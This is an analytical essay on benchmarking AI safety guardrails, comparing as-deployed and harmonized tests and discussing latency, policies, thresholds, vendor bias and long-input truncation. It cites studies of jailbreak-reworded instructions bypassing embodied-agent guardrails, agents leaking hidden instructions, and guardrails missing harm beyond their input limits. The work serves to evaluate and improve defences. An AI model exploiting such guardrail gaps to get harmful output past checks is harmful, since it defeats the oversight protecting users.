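Artificial Analysis measured latency, the delay a guardrail adds, on 450 of the prompts. It sent one request at a time and discarded 20 warm-up requests. It ran every model except omni-moderation on its own servers with powerful B200-class data-center chips, and timed them on the same machine. It could reach omni-moderation only over the internet, but that measurement is realistic because OpenAI's customers also have to wait for the network. The other measurements come closer to a harmonized comparison, but a company with slower chips or many simultaneous requests would see longer delays.

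### Whose deployment?

Even when a guardrail runs in its native format, the tester may have to decide how to count its verdicts. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* lists three possible verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. A companion page, *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, explains that "controversial" means the harm depends on context. Artificial Analysis reduces all verdicts to safe or unsafe, so "controversial" has to count as one or the other. If Qwen3Guard called 10% of the unsafe prompts and 10% of the safe ones controversial, counting those as unsafe instead of safe would raise its sensitivity by 10 points and lower its specificity by 10. Both versions are legitimate deployments, since a children's app might block controversial messages that a news site would allow.

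The problem is bigger for guardrails that take a policy at run time, because the policies that Artificial Analysis wrote for the three types in its benchmark don't cover the same things. Only the policy for Granite Guardian mentions attempts to jailbreak the main model, meaning to trick it into ignoring its safety rules. The policy for ShieldGemma leaves out sexual exploitation, which the policies for Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard include. Some of the difference between these guardrails' scores may therefore come from how the testers wrote the policies.

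The guardrails' documented policies also differ. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe request. NVIDIA's template for Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard lists "Sexual" as an unsafe category, with no stated exception for consenting adults. Two guardrails could follow their instructions correctly and return opposite verdicts on the same request, and one of them would be scored as wrong because it disagreed with the dataset's label.

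Open-weight models can also perform differently depending on who hosts them. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with copies it ran itself, and 24 scored statistically below those copies. For gpt-oss-120B, which is also in the guardrail benchmark, 5 of 16 hosted versions fell short, and scores ranged from 78.2% to 104.0% of what the firm's own copy scored. Some hosts cut off long outputs, while others got less reasoning out of the model or mishandled its calls to other software.

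These tests covered tool use, science questions and long documents. A guardrail that only writes "safe" or "unsafe" would probably be affected less, but one that reasons at length first could hit the same output limits. Since Artificial Analysis ran its own copies of the open-weight guardrails, its results are most relevant to customers who also run their own.

In another project, Artificial Analysis defines deployment from an attacker's point of view. Its Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how well chat models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The testers use proprietary models through the developers' own services but run open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. An attacker who downloads a model has no reason to install a guardrail. But if a bank puts the same model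 on its website, it has good reason to add one, and the result for the bare model would then understate how well the bank's chatbot is protected.

"As deployed" is ambiguous unless the tester says who is deploying the guardrail and how. The default configuration, the best one an expert could find and the one most customers use may all differ. Schwartz and Lellouch wanted each treatment given under the conditions that suit it best, which favors testing the expert's configuration. A company without a machine-learning team may care more about how the default performs.

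### Would guardrails have caught real failures?

Another way to make a test realistic is to use conversations that caused trouble. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing company Giskard reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 failures with enough of the conversation on record to use. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay said the Holocaust was made up. In another, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. The researchers also made a safe version of each conversation by rewriting the chatbot's replies and leaving the user's messages unchanged.

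They then asked how many of the failures ten moderation systems would have caught.

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Sensitivity | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76% | 35 | 51% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 69% | 8 | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 56% | 33 | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 17 | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 49% | 1 | 1% |
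| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 43% | 12 | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 43% | 19 | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 12 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

Most of the false positive rates here differ from the published ones because Le Jeune and colleagues divided false alarms by all alarms instead of by the 68 safe conversations. Their method gives 40% for LLM Guard instead of 51%, and 33% for Granite Guardian instead of 25%.

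Six of the ten systems caught fewer than half of the failures, and the one that caught the most also flagged half of the safe conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues give several reasons for the missed failures. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved misinformation, which a classifier can't reliably detect without a source of facts to check against. Some failures became apparent only over several messages, and none of the ten systems could take in a full conversation. Other failures broke a company's rules, such as when a chatbot promised a discount it had no authority to offer.

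The researchers wanted to know whether a company that had installed one of the moderation systems would have avoided the incident. For many incidents, it would not have. A defender of the systems could object that most of them were never meant to catch false claims or unauthorized discounts. That objection would be fair if the researchers had been judging the quality of the models inside, but a product's intended use doesn't change whether it would have prevented the incident.

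The researchers also tried three general-purpose language models as moderators. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the unsafe conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51, with at most five false alarms each. The researchers gave these models whole conversations, with RealHarm's own list of hazards as the policy. We can't infer that GPT-4o is a better classifier than the model inside Azure's service, because the policy and the context differed too. A company can still reasonably conclude that a general model with a suitable written policy is worth trying, if it can afford the cost and tolerate the delay. It should expect worse results than these, since the researchers derived the list of hazards from the same kind of incidents they used in the test.

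The test was also less realistic than it looks. For systems that judge single messages, Le Jeune and colleagues checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the unsafe conversations but only the chatbot's messages in the safe ones. A system that flagged only a hostile user message would therefore get credit for catching the unsafe conversation and no false alarm for the safe version, even though the same message appears in both. A live product that screened users' messages would have interrupted both conversations.

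With only 68 failures, small differences between the systems mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Azure's sensitivity runs from about 37% to 60%, which includes the results for four other systems. Le Jeune and colleagues say they did not set out to rank the systems and warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark. The data are enough to show that Azure caught far more failures than OpenAI's service, but not that it was better than Llama Guard.

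### When a common format breaks a guardrail

Researchers sometimes run guardrails in their native formats because a shared format doesn't work. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guardrail that reads the record of everything an AI agent has done and decides whether the agent may send its final reply. The guardrail writes an analysis and then a judgment. When the researchers tried to make Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard answer in the same format, both produced invalid or incompatible outputs, so the researchers went back to each model's own format.

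This supports the idea that equal conditions can be unfair. A guardrail trained to write "unsafe" and a category code may recognize a dangerous reply but fail to write a structured essay about it. If the researchers had required the common format, they would partly have been measuring how well each model follows unfamiliar instructions. The evidence is thin because it is only a remark about preliminary checks, with no count of how often the outputs failed. But it is unlikely to reflect bias in favor of AgentDoG, because the decision not to require the common format helped its competitors.

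The researchers used three sets of cases and counted how many unsafe replies got through. The competitors did well on some tests and badly on others when used in their own formats.

| Guardrail | ClawSafety (16 cases) | AgentHazard (260 cases) | CIK-Bench (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 109 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 7 | 109 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4 | 109 | 14 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 4 | 76 | 30 |
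| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 3 | 70 | 15 |

Llama Guard did about as well as the larger AgentDoG model on CIK-Bench, where a failure to produce readable answers could have made it look useless. It stopped none of the AgentHazard cases, in which agents leak hidden instructions and similar information. An as-deployed test can't show whether it failed because the model doesn't recognize leaks, because its policy doesn't forbid them, or because its format doesn't suit records of agents' actions. Someone choosing a guardrail against leaks can rule out Llama Guard in this configuration without knowing the reason, but someone trying to build a better guardrail needs to know it.

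The format also affects speed. *AgentDoG 1.5* emphasizes that the first token arrives in less than a second. But the judgment comes after the analysis, and on ClawSafety the larger model writes about 409 tokens at roughly 0.021 seconds each, so a verdict takes close to 9 seconds. Llama Guard writes about three tokens and takes about 0.1 seconds. If it had been able to use the common format, a 400-token analysis would have added more than 4 seconds and reduced its main practical advantage.

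### Services that change

A common objection to testing hosted services is that the results go out of date. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it. A company that reads a ranking from March and signs a contract in November may get a different model from the one tested, and the provider may not have announced the change.

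Harmonizing the test wouldn't solve this problem, because no outside tester can freeze a model on someone else's servers. Researchers could test only open-weight models, whose weights they can keep, but then their results wouldn't cover the hosted services that many companies use. Even open-weight guardrails can disappear as hosted products. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* as having no provider there since November 30, 2026. Customers who relied on OpenRouter for it would have to find another host or run the weights themselves.

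A better response is to treat each result as a measurement of a product at a particular time. Artificial Analysis dates each result in its index of hosted models, and it measured the current set between October 8 and November 4, 2026. It also warns that raw scores on one of its tests aren't comparable with those from the previous version, because it corrected two answers and changed the grading model. Since tests can change as well as products, readers need a record of both to tell why a score changed.

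Customers can do some of this themselves. They can request a dated version where the provider offers one, as OpenAI does, and send it the same few hundred prompts every month. A few changed verdicts on borderline prompts may be noise. If many change at once, the service has probably changed, and customers should recheck their thresholds.

### Settings that customers don't use

Another objection is that customers may not use the settings in a developer's documentation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* (2026) describes a guardrail whose main purpose is to enforce policies that developers write themselves. Artificial Analysis ran it with the standard list of harms in NVIDIA's template. That configuration is documented, but the results may be a poor guide to how well the guardrail enforces a custom policy, such as a bank's rule against giving investment advice.

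In its benchmark, Artificial Analysis sent every prompt straight to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI uses its own internal reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, more selectively. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that smaller, faster classifiers first choose which content Safety Reasoner should assess. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

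The difference can be large. Suppose the small classifiers forward 90% of unsafe messages and 10% of safe ones to the reasoning classifier, which then flags 90% of the unsafe messages it receives and 5% of the safe ones. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of unsafe messages and wrongly flag 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of safe ones. The reasoning classifier alone would catch 90% and wrongly flag 5%, if it did equally well on the messages that the small classifiers would not have forwarded. Testing the reasoning classifier alone would therefore overstate the combined system's sensitivity and greatly overstate its false alarm rate.

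This objection is a good reason to doubt that one as-deployed result applies to every customer, but it doesn't favor harmonized tests, whose settings may be even further from what customers use. Testers could instead ask customers how they configure their guardrails and test the most common arrangements. Audits of live systems test whatever a company is actually running. For an individual buyer, the most useful test is on its own messages with its own settings. NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, similarly recommends additional testing with data from the intended use, both of the separate parts and of the whole system. A public benchmark can narrow the candidates to two or three before a company spends money on its own tests.

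### Short prompts and long documents

A test that leaves input limits in place shows their effect only if some inputs exceed them. XSTest prompts are typically a single sentence, so a limit of 8K tokens and one of 128K have the same effect on them. Records of AI agents are longer, but those in ATBench, one of the test sets for *AgentDoG 1.5*, average 3,950 tokens, so a record of average length still fits within 8K.

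Suppose guardrail A can read up to 8K tokens and catches 80% of the harmful passages it reads, while guardrail B can read up to 128K tokens and catches 70%. On short prompts, A's sensitivity is 10 points higher. On documents of 20K tokens, each with one harmful passage at a random place, A reads the passage only 40% of the time, so its sensitivity falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%. B's sensitivity stays at 70% if length doesn't affect its accuracy.

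Which guardrail is better for a company then depends on what its users send. If a share *s* of the harmful inputs are long documents and the rest are short prompts, A's overall sensitivity is

80% × (1 − *s*) + 32% × *s*.

This falls below 70% once *s* is more than about 21%. If the two have similar rates of false alarms, a company whose users mostly type questions should choose A. A company whose users upload contracts should probably choose B.

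If the reason for testing guardrails as deployed is that input limits matter to users, the test therefore has to include inputs long enough to exceed those limits. Otherwise the results will reflect A's more accurate classifications but not its inability to process text beyond its limit.

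## The case for comparing guardrails under the same conditions

On long documents, guardrail B from the last example beats guardrail A by 70% to 32%. An as-deployed test would show this gap but not its cause. If a tester split every document into 8K pieces for both guardrails, and splitting didn't affect their accuracy, A would win by 80% to 70%. A company that can split its own documents might therefore do better with A, although A would then have three chances to raise a false alarm on each document.

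### Finding the cause

Only a controlled test can show why one guardrail beats another. Suppose guardrail C catches 80% of harmful messages as shipped and guardrail D catches 50%. A tester lowers D's threshold until D raises false alarms as often as C, and D's sensitivity rises to 70%. The tester then gives D the policy that C uses, and D's sensitivity rises to 78%. The original gap of 30 points breaks down as

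30 = 20 (threshold) + 8 (policy) + 2 (everything else).

D's developer knows that a new threshold would close most of the gap, while a better model might add little. A customer who sets the threshold and writes the policy can expect similar protection from either guardrail, even though C easily won the as-deployed test. How much of the gap each change explains can depend on the order of the changes, because a better policy may help more once the threshold is right, so a careful tester also makes them in reverse order.

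*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) uses this kind of design for guardrails that check an AI agent's actions. The same language model judges twice whether a proposed action breaks a fixed policy, first seeing only the action, then also seeing the full state of the agent's surroundings. If it catches more violations the second time, the extra information made the difference, and a developer should try giving the guardrail more context before paying for a larger model.

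### One agent, six guardrails

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* holds the agent fixed and changes the guardrail. The agent plans household tasks and carries them out in a simulator. The researchers attached six guardrails to it one at a time, running two of them at different stages and with different inputs, for a total of twelve configurations. They used 300 harmful instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and 300 harmless ones. They reworded the harmful instructions by five methods designed to get past safety checks.

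The researchers measured two failure rates. The bypass rate is the share of harmful instructions on which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share that end in harm in the simulator, which is usually lower because the agent sometimes fails to carry out the instruction. They ran everything with GPT-4o as the agent's planner and again with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Guardrail | Missed, GPT-4o | Harm, GPT-4o | Missed, DeepSeek | Harm, DeepSeek |
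|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 41.9% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% | 47.9% | 24.6% |
| EMBGuard (instruction text only) | 33.1% | 19.7% | 32.1% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (instruction text only) | 40.0% | 20.1% | 40.3% | 17.7% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 79.9% | 31.6% |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% | 92.7% | 23.7% |

Bypass rates and harm rates can rank guardrails differently. RoboGuard with GPT-4o has the highest bypass rate of the twelve configurations but ranks seventh on harm. RoboGuard checks the agent's plan against safety rules and can send a bad plan back for revision. The researchers credit these revisions for the lower rate of harm. But they define a bypass as a case where the guardrail never intervenes, so revisions couldn't have prevented harm in those cases. Their explanation holds only if they counted some revised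 plans as bypasses.

Because the agent is the same, the researchers can also tell when a guardrail makes it complete fewer harmless tasks. RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the agent takes it, allows the least harm but blocks 91% of the harmless instructions. With GPT-4o, the agent completes 11% of its harmless tasks under RoboSafe, compared with 65% when it has no guardrail.

The most informative comparisons are between versions of the same guardrail. The researchers ran Llama Guard and EMBGuard at two stages each, with text alone and then with the agent's camera image added. The version with the image missed more harmful instructions in all four pairs, with both agents. When Llama Guard checked GPT-4o's plans, for example, adding the image raised its bypass rate from 44% to 66%. The researchers suggest that the image dilutes the signs of danger in the text because it mostly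 shows ordinary household objects.

Another explanation is that the image makes the guardrail more lenient in general. Llama Guard's false positive rate on plans also fell, from 22% to 12%, and raising the threshold would likewise reduce both correct and false flags. To separate the explanations, a tester could lower the threshold for the version with the image until its false positive rate returned to 22%, then check its sensitivity. A rough calculation, which assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless items follow normal curves with the same spread, gives a sensitivity of about 50%, compared with 56% without the image and 34% with the image at the original threshold. On that estimate, the image does make Llama Guard worse at distinguishing harmful plans from harmless ones, but by much less than the drop from 56% to 34% suggests.

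The results with the second agent give some evidence about what carries over to a different deployment. When they read only the instruction, Llama Guard and EMBGuard miss almost the same share with both agents. MADRA, in which several AI agents debate whether an instruction is safe, also reads only the instruction, but it falls from second to eighth place on harm. The researchers attribute this drop to some attacks adapting to the agent, which made the instructions different. But one of the attacks they cite uses a fixed template, and Llama Guard missed 38% of those instructions with either agent, while MADRA's misses rose from 30% to 61%. Something in MADRA may have changed along with the agent, perhaps the language model its debaters use.

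Each guardrail kept its own rules and threshold, so differences in the benchmark results can be attributed to the guardrails as complete packages, but not to the models inside them.

### Identical text, different rules

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from weaker controls. They gave the same 258 counseling transcripts to OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. They ran each transcript five times and took the majority verdict to reduce the effect of random variation. They write that using identical text ensures that differences in the outputs reflect true variations in model behavior.

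Giving the systems identical text rules out only differences in input as an explanation for their different results. Their policies, thresholds and templates still differed, and the policies had a large effect. OpenAI's service flagged 2% of the material, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice, and counselors routinely give advice. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged roughly 3%, close to the other two. Kim and colleagues recognize that this category explains most of the difference, but that explanation undercuts their claim about identical text.

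The category also affects how to read the accuracy figures. Llama Guard has the highest sensitivity of the three systems, 34% compared with 9% for OpenAI and 3% for ShieldGemma. But Kim and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a reader can work out the specificity:

specificity = 2 × balanced accuracy − sensitivity = 2 × 0.509 − 0.343 ≈ 0.675.

Llama Guard therefore flagged about 33% of the safe items and 34% of the harmful ones, which is close to guessing. (Those rates don't fit an overall flag rate of 28%, so the two analyses may have counted different things.) Its higher sensitivity seems to come from flagging more items of both kinds. The published sensitivities are also consistent with a sample of only 35 harmful items, of which Llama Guard would have caught 12.

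The labels add another difference because two of the researchers labeled the transcripts using OpenAI's categories, which don't include specialized advice. A system that correctly applied Llama Guard's policy would lose points for flagging such advice.

Kim and colleagues tried to harmonize the policies by giving each system another's category definitions. They report that this produced no meaningful or reliable results, because a service like OpenAI's has fixed categories. A tester could partly solve the problem by harmonizing the outputs instead. Llama Guard names the category behind each flag, so the tester can ignore flags for specialized advice and compare the three systems on the harms they all cover. The thresholds would still differ, but OpenAI's service returns scores, so the tester could at least check whether a lower threshold would have caught more.

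### When the tester sells one of the products

A company that compares its own guardrail with its competitors' has to configure the competitors' products, and it has little incentive to do it well. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much one such choice, the prompt, can change the ranking of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They tested six models on 11 tasks with about 40 reasonable prompts per task. By giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst, they could put any of the six in first place, including the one that came last under the default prompts. Even when the other models kept their defaults, choosing the best prompts for one model moved it from fifth place to third.

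Drug companies have a similar freedom when they choose the dose of a competitor's drug. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. Two physicians read 30 abstracts of company-sponsored trials, with the drug names and doses hidden, and judged which drug came out better. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27. For some pairs of drugs, the winner depended on which manufacturer sponsored the trial.

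Heres and colleagues then looked for features of the trials that could have favored the sponsor. Some competitors of olanzapine capped its dose at 15 mg a day, although Heres and colleagues describe 20 mg as the most effective dose. Some competitors of risperidone allowed up to 12 mg, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 mg increased side effects without working better. Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove these choices changed the results, and that most of the problems they found were subtle.

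Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, published a comparison that raises the same concern. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested the company's service alongside four competing ones, several open models and four general-purpose language models. The table gives the services' F1 scores on five sets of attacks.

| Service | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Long prompts | Advanced jailbreaks | XTRAM |
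|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.941 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.994 | 0.854 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.710 | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.432 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.077 | 0.816 |

Enkrypt's service leads on three of the five sets and is a close second on the other two. Enkrypt's researchers assembled the long prompts and the advanced jailbreaks for this comparison, and several of the researchers had earlier helped create SAGE. The service's largest lead is on the long prompts, which its researchers designed to exploit the input limits of many guardrails. It's reasonable to test input limits because customers care about them, but a company that knows its product handles long inputs well can expect to win such a test.

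A bigger problem is that the description of the method doesn't give the competitors' settings. Azure's score of 0.010 on SAGE means it caught almost nothing, which could reflect a poor model, a high threshold or a disabled feature. In the RealHarm test, Azure caught far more failures than OpenAI's service, the reverse of their order here. Both results could be right, since the two tests used different material, but the contrast is a reason to want the settings.

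Bedrock has the reverse problem on a set of everyday prompts, with an F1 of 0.112. If all of those prompts are harmless, it let through only about 6% of them. A customer seeing that result would probably change a setting before going live. Kumar and colleagues may have run every service with its default settings, which would be a legitimate test of the services as deployed but wouldn't show that Enkrypt has the better model.

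A harmonized test would limit a tester's freedom to choose thresholds. If every guardrail has to run at the same false positive rate, the tester can't give one a threshold that catches almost nothing and another a threshold that blocks almost everything.

It would not remove the incentive to publish selectively, which later evidence from medicine suggests may matter more. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its manufacturer, Wyeth, paid for, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

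Oostrom found that dose, length of trial and the kinds of patients explained little of this difference. Most of it arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. This doesn't refute Heres and colleagues, who looked at individual trials and didn't claim to measure the effect of dose. But it means a company could run ten perfectly harmonized comparisons and publish only the one it won. Oostrom found a smaller difference among preregistered trials, so a guardrail company could make its results more credible by publishing its test plan first.

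Heres and colleagues also suggest asking the competing drug's manufacturer what dose to use, since it knows the drug best. A guardrail company could easily do the same by sending each competitor the planned settings before the test and publishing the reply. Blinding would be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* left out unblinded trials on the grounds that they favored the sponsor. A guardrail company could hide the products' names from the people who label disputed messages, but probably not from the people who configure the products.

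### Is any common condition fair?

The main objection to harmonized tests is that any choice of common condition will suit some guardrails better than others. Trials of antipsychotics have the same problem. The treatment guideline that Heres and colleagues used recommends 10 to 30 mg a day of olanzapine and 2 to 8 mg of risperidone. A trial that gave 10 mg a day of each would put olanzapine at the bottom of its recommended range and risperidone above the top of its range. A shared threshold of 0.5 can be just as unequal if one guardrail tends to give higher scores than another.

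Apparently neutral settings can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lets ten guardrails keep their own prompts but gives them all the same temperature and a limit of 128 output tokens. That limit would cut off a guardrail that writes a long analysis before its verdict, but not one that writes only "unsafe". By contrast, *Bielik Guard* (2026), from the makers of a Polish guardrail, has people label the test messages separately under each guardrail's own policy. This is fair to each policy, but the number of unsafe messages then differs between guardrails, and precision depends on that number.

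The comparison by Kuamr and colleagues contains a small experiment on this question. They used four general-purpose language models as guardrails and gave all four the same prompt, in three versions. These are the F1 scores on WildJailbreak:

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.906 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| Detailed | 0.927 | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
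| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.895 |

Each prompt produces a different winner. Some of the margins are tiny and could be noise, but Mistral's move from third to first to last is harder to explain that way. All three tests are harmonized, yet a tester who ran only one would have reported its ranking without seeing that it depended on the prompt.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

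tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The four models above form six pairs. Mistral ranks below both Claude and GPT-4o with the simple prompt and above both with the detailed one. This reverses two pairs and leaves four unchanged, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

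Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, studied the same issue on a larger scale, for tests of chatbots. Many such tests use a language model to judge whether each of the chatbot's answers is harmful. Zhang collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 prompts that were worded differently but defined harm the same way.

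| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The harmful rates vary a lot, and much of the variation comes from small changes in wording. The rankings of the six models are much more stable, with a mean tau of 0.89. The rankings under two prompts typically differ on at most one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek is the least safe under every prompt.

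The rankings differ mostly in the middle. To test how much the order depended on the particular requests, Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests and recalculated the rankings. In 84% of the samples, at least two prompts produced opposite orders for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Kimi and Claude, it was 68%. Zhang describes MiniMax's place as the safest model as stable, but the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 also varied between prompts in 52% of the samples, so only DeepSeek's place at the bottom is secure.

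These results support testing guardrails under the same conditions, within limits. An arbitrary shared condition can reliably reveal large differences between guardrails but not small ones, and the scores mean little apart from the condition that produced them.

But the tau of 0.89 is probably too optimistic for guardrails. The prompt in Zhang's study goes to the judge, and a stricter judge tends to raise every model's harmful rate together. Guardrails receive the prompt themselves, and each may react to it differently. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found much less agreement in a setup closer to a guardrail test. They ranked five language models on eight tasks with one fixed prompt per task, then ranked them again after software had improved the prompt separately for each model. The mean tau between the two rankings was 0.23, so on average about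 four of the ten pairs changed places. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) also reports that the best-performing prompts changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks.

### Varying the condition or tuning every guardrail

One good reply to the objection is to vary the common condition and report all the results. A tester could run every guardrail under ten reasonable policies, or at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and report how often each one wins. If C beats D under all ten policies, the choice of policy doesn't matter much. If C wins six times and D four, the test doesn't show which is better. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend this approach for embedding models. It takes more testing, and someone still has to decide which policies count as reasonable, but a biased tester would have to skew the whole set of policies instead of just one.

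Another option is to give each guardrail the same chance to do well instead of the same settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving every learning algorithm in a comparison "a comparable opportunity to perform well". For guardrails, a tester might try 20 prompts and 20 thresholds for each one on a practice set, keep its best combination, and then run the real test on new messages.

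Equal effort is hard to define. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that build machine-learning models automatically, all with the same nominal time budget. Two stopped when the time ran out, but the third, which the researchers had built, could run over. The researchers recommend reporting the time each system actually used. Guardrail testers should likewise report how many settings they tried for each product, especially if one of the products is their own.

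Tuning also adds noise. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, so some of the changes in rank may come from luck in the search for prompts, and sometimes the optimized prompt made a model worse. Repeating the search several times for each guardrail would show how much of its lead over the others is due to luck.

Equal tuning also changes what the test measures. A test with one fixed prompt gives the guardrails equal conditions in Schwartz and Lellouch's sense. Tuning each guardrail moves the test towards optimal conditions for each, which they associated with pragmatic trials. The result shows how well each guardrail could work for a customer who puts in a given amount of effort. It no longer isolates the effect of the model, because a guardrail with more to adjust, such as gpt-oss-safeguard with its written policy, has more room to improve.

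## Truncated inputs, failed calls and unreadable outputs

A guardrail may not return a verdict on everything a user sends. It may receive only the beginning of a long document, the service may refuse to process a message that looks dangerous, or the model may write something the parser can't turn into a flag. The tester then has to decide whether to count the case as a failure of the guardrail or a fault in the test.

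It helps to ask whether a customer would have had the same problem. Input limits affect customers too, so an as-deployed comparison counts the harm a guardrail misses beyond its limit. If a call fails because of a bug in the tester's own software, customers won't be affected, and the tester should fix the bug and run the input again. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) reports such a bug in a test of AI assistants for biology. The test software read the visible text of each reply but not a separate field that marked refusals, so it couldn't recognize a refusal. Mahato stopped after a few prompts, fixed the software and started again.

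### Input limits

Documented input limits vary by a factor of 250. Mahato gives the limit for Granite Guardian HAP 38M, IBM's small toxicity classifier, and *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit for Llama Guard 3. The word counts assume about 1.3 tokens per English word.

| Guardrail | Limit in tokens | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian HAP 38M | 512 | 400 |
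| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 8K | 6,000 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, hosted by Featherless | 32K | 25,000 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA's own figure | 128K | 100,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 128K | 100,000 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | None stated in the information for developers | – |

Mahato truncated inputs to the IBM classifier at 512 tokens. After silent truncation, a guardrail may return "safe" for a document it mostly didn't process. Returning an error would be safer in one respect, because the developer would know that the input hadn't been checked.

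A high limit doesn't guarantee good performance on long inputs either. Liu and colleagues built the guardrail GuardReasoner on the same base model as Llama Guard 3. It writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They truncated its training examples at 2,048 tokens, so it can accept inputs far longer than any it trained on.

### Harm that a guardrail reads and misses

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how well guardrails find harmful text in long inputs. They took safe and unsafe messages from existing guardrail benchmarks and padded each one with harmless passages from English Wikipedia. The combined inputs had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the message at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. To keep harmful material out of the padding, they discarded every passage that any of several guardrails flagged. They ran 13 models on the resulting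 30,400 inputs. Two of the models ran in both a strict and a loose mode, making 15 configurations.

These are the results for six of them:

| Guardrail | Sensitivity, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Specificity, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 67% to 78% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 82% to 89% |
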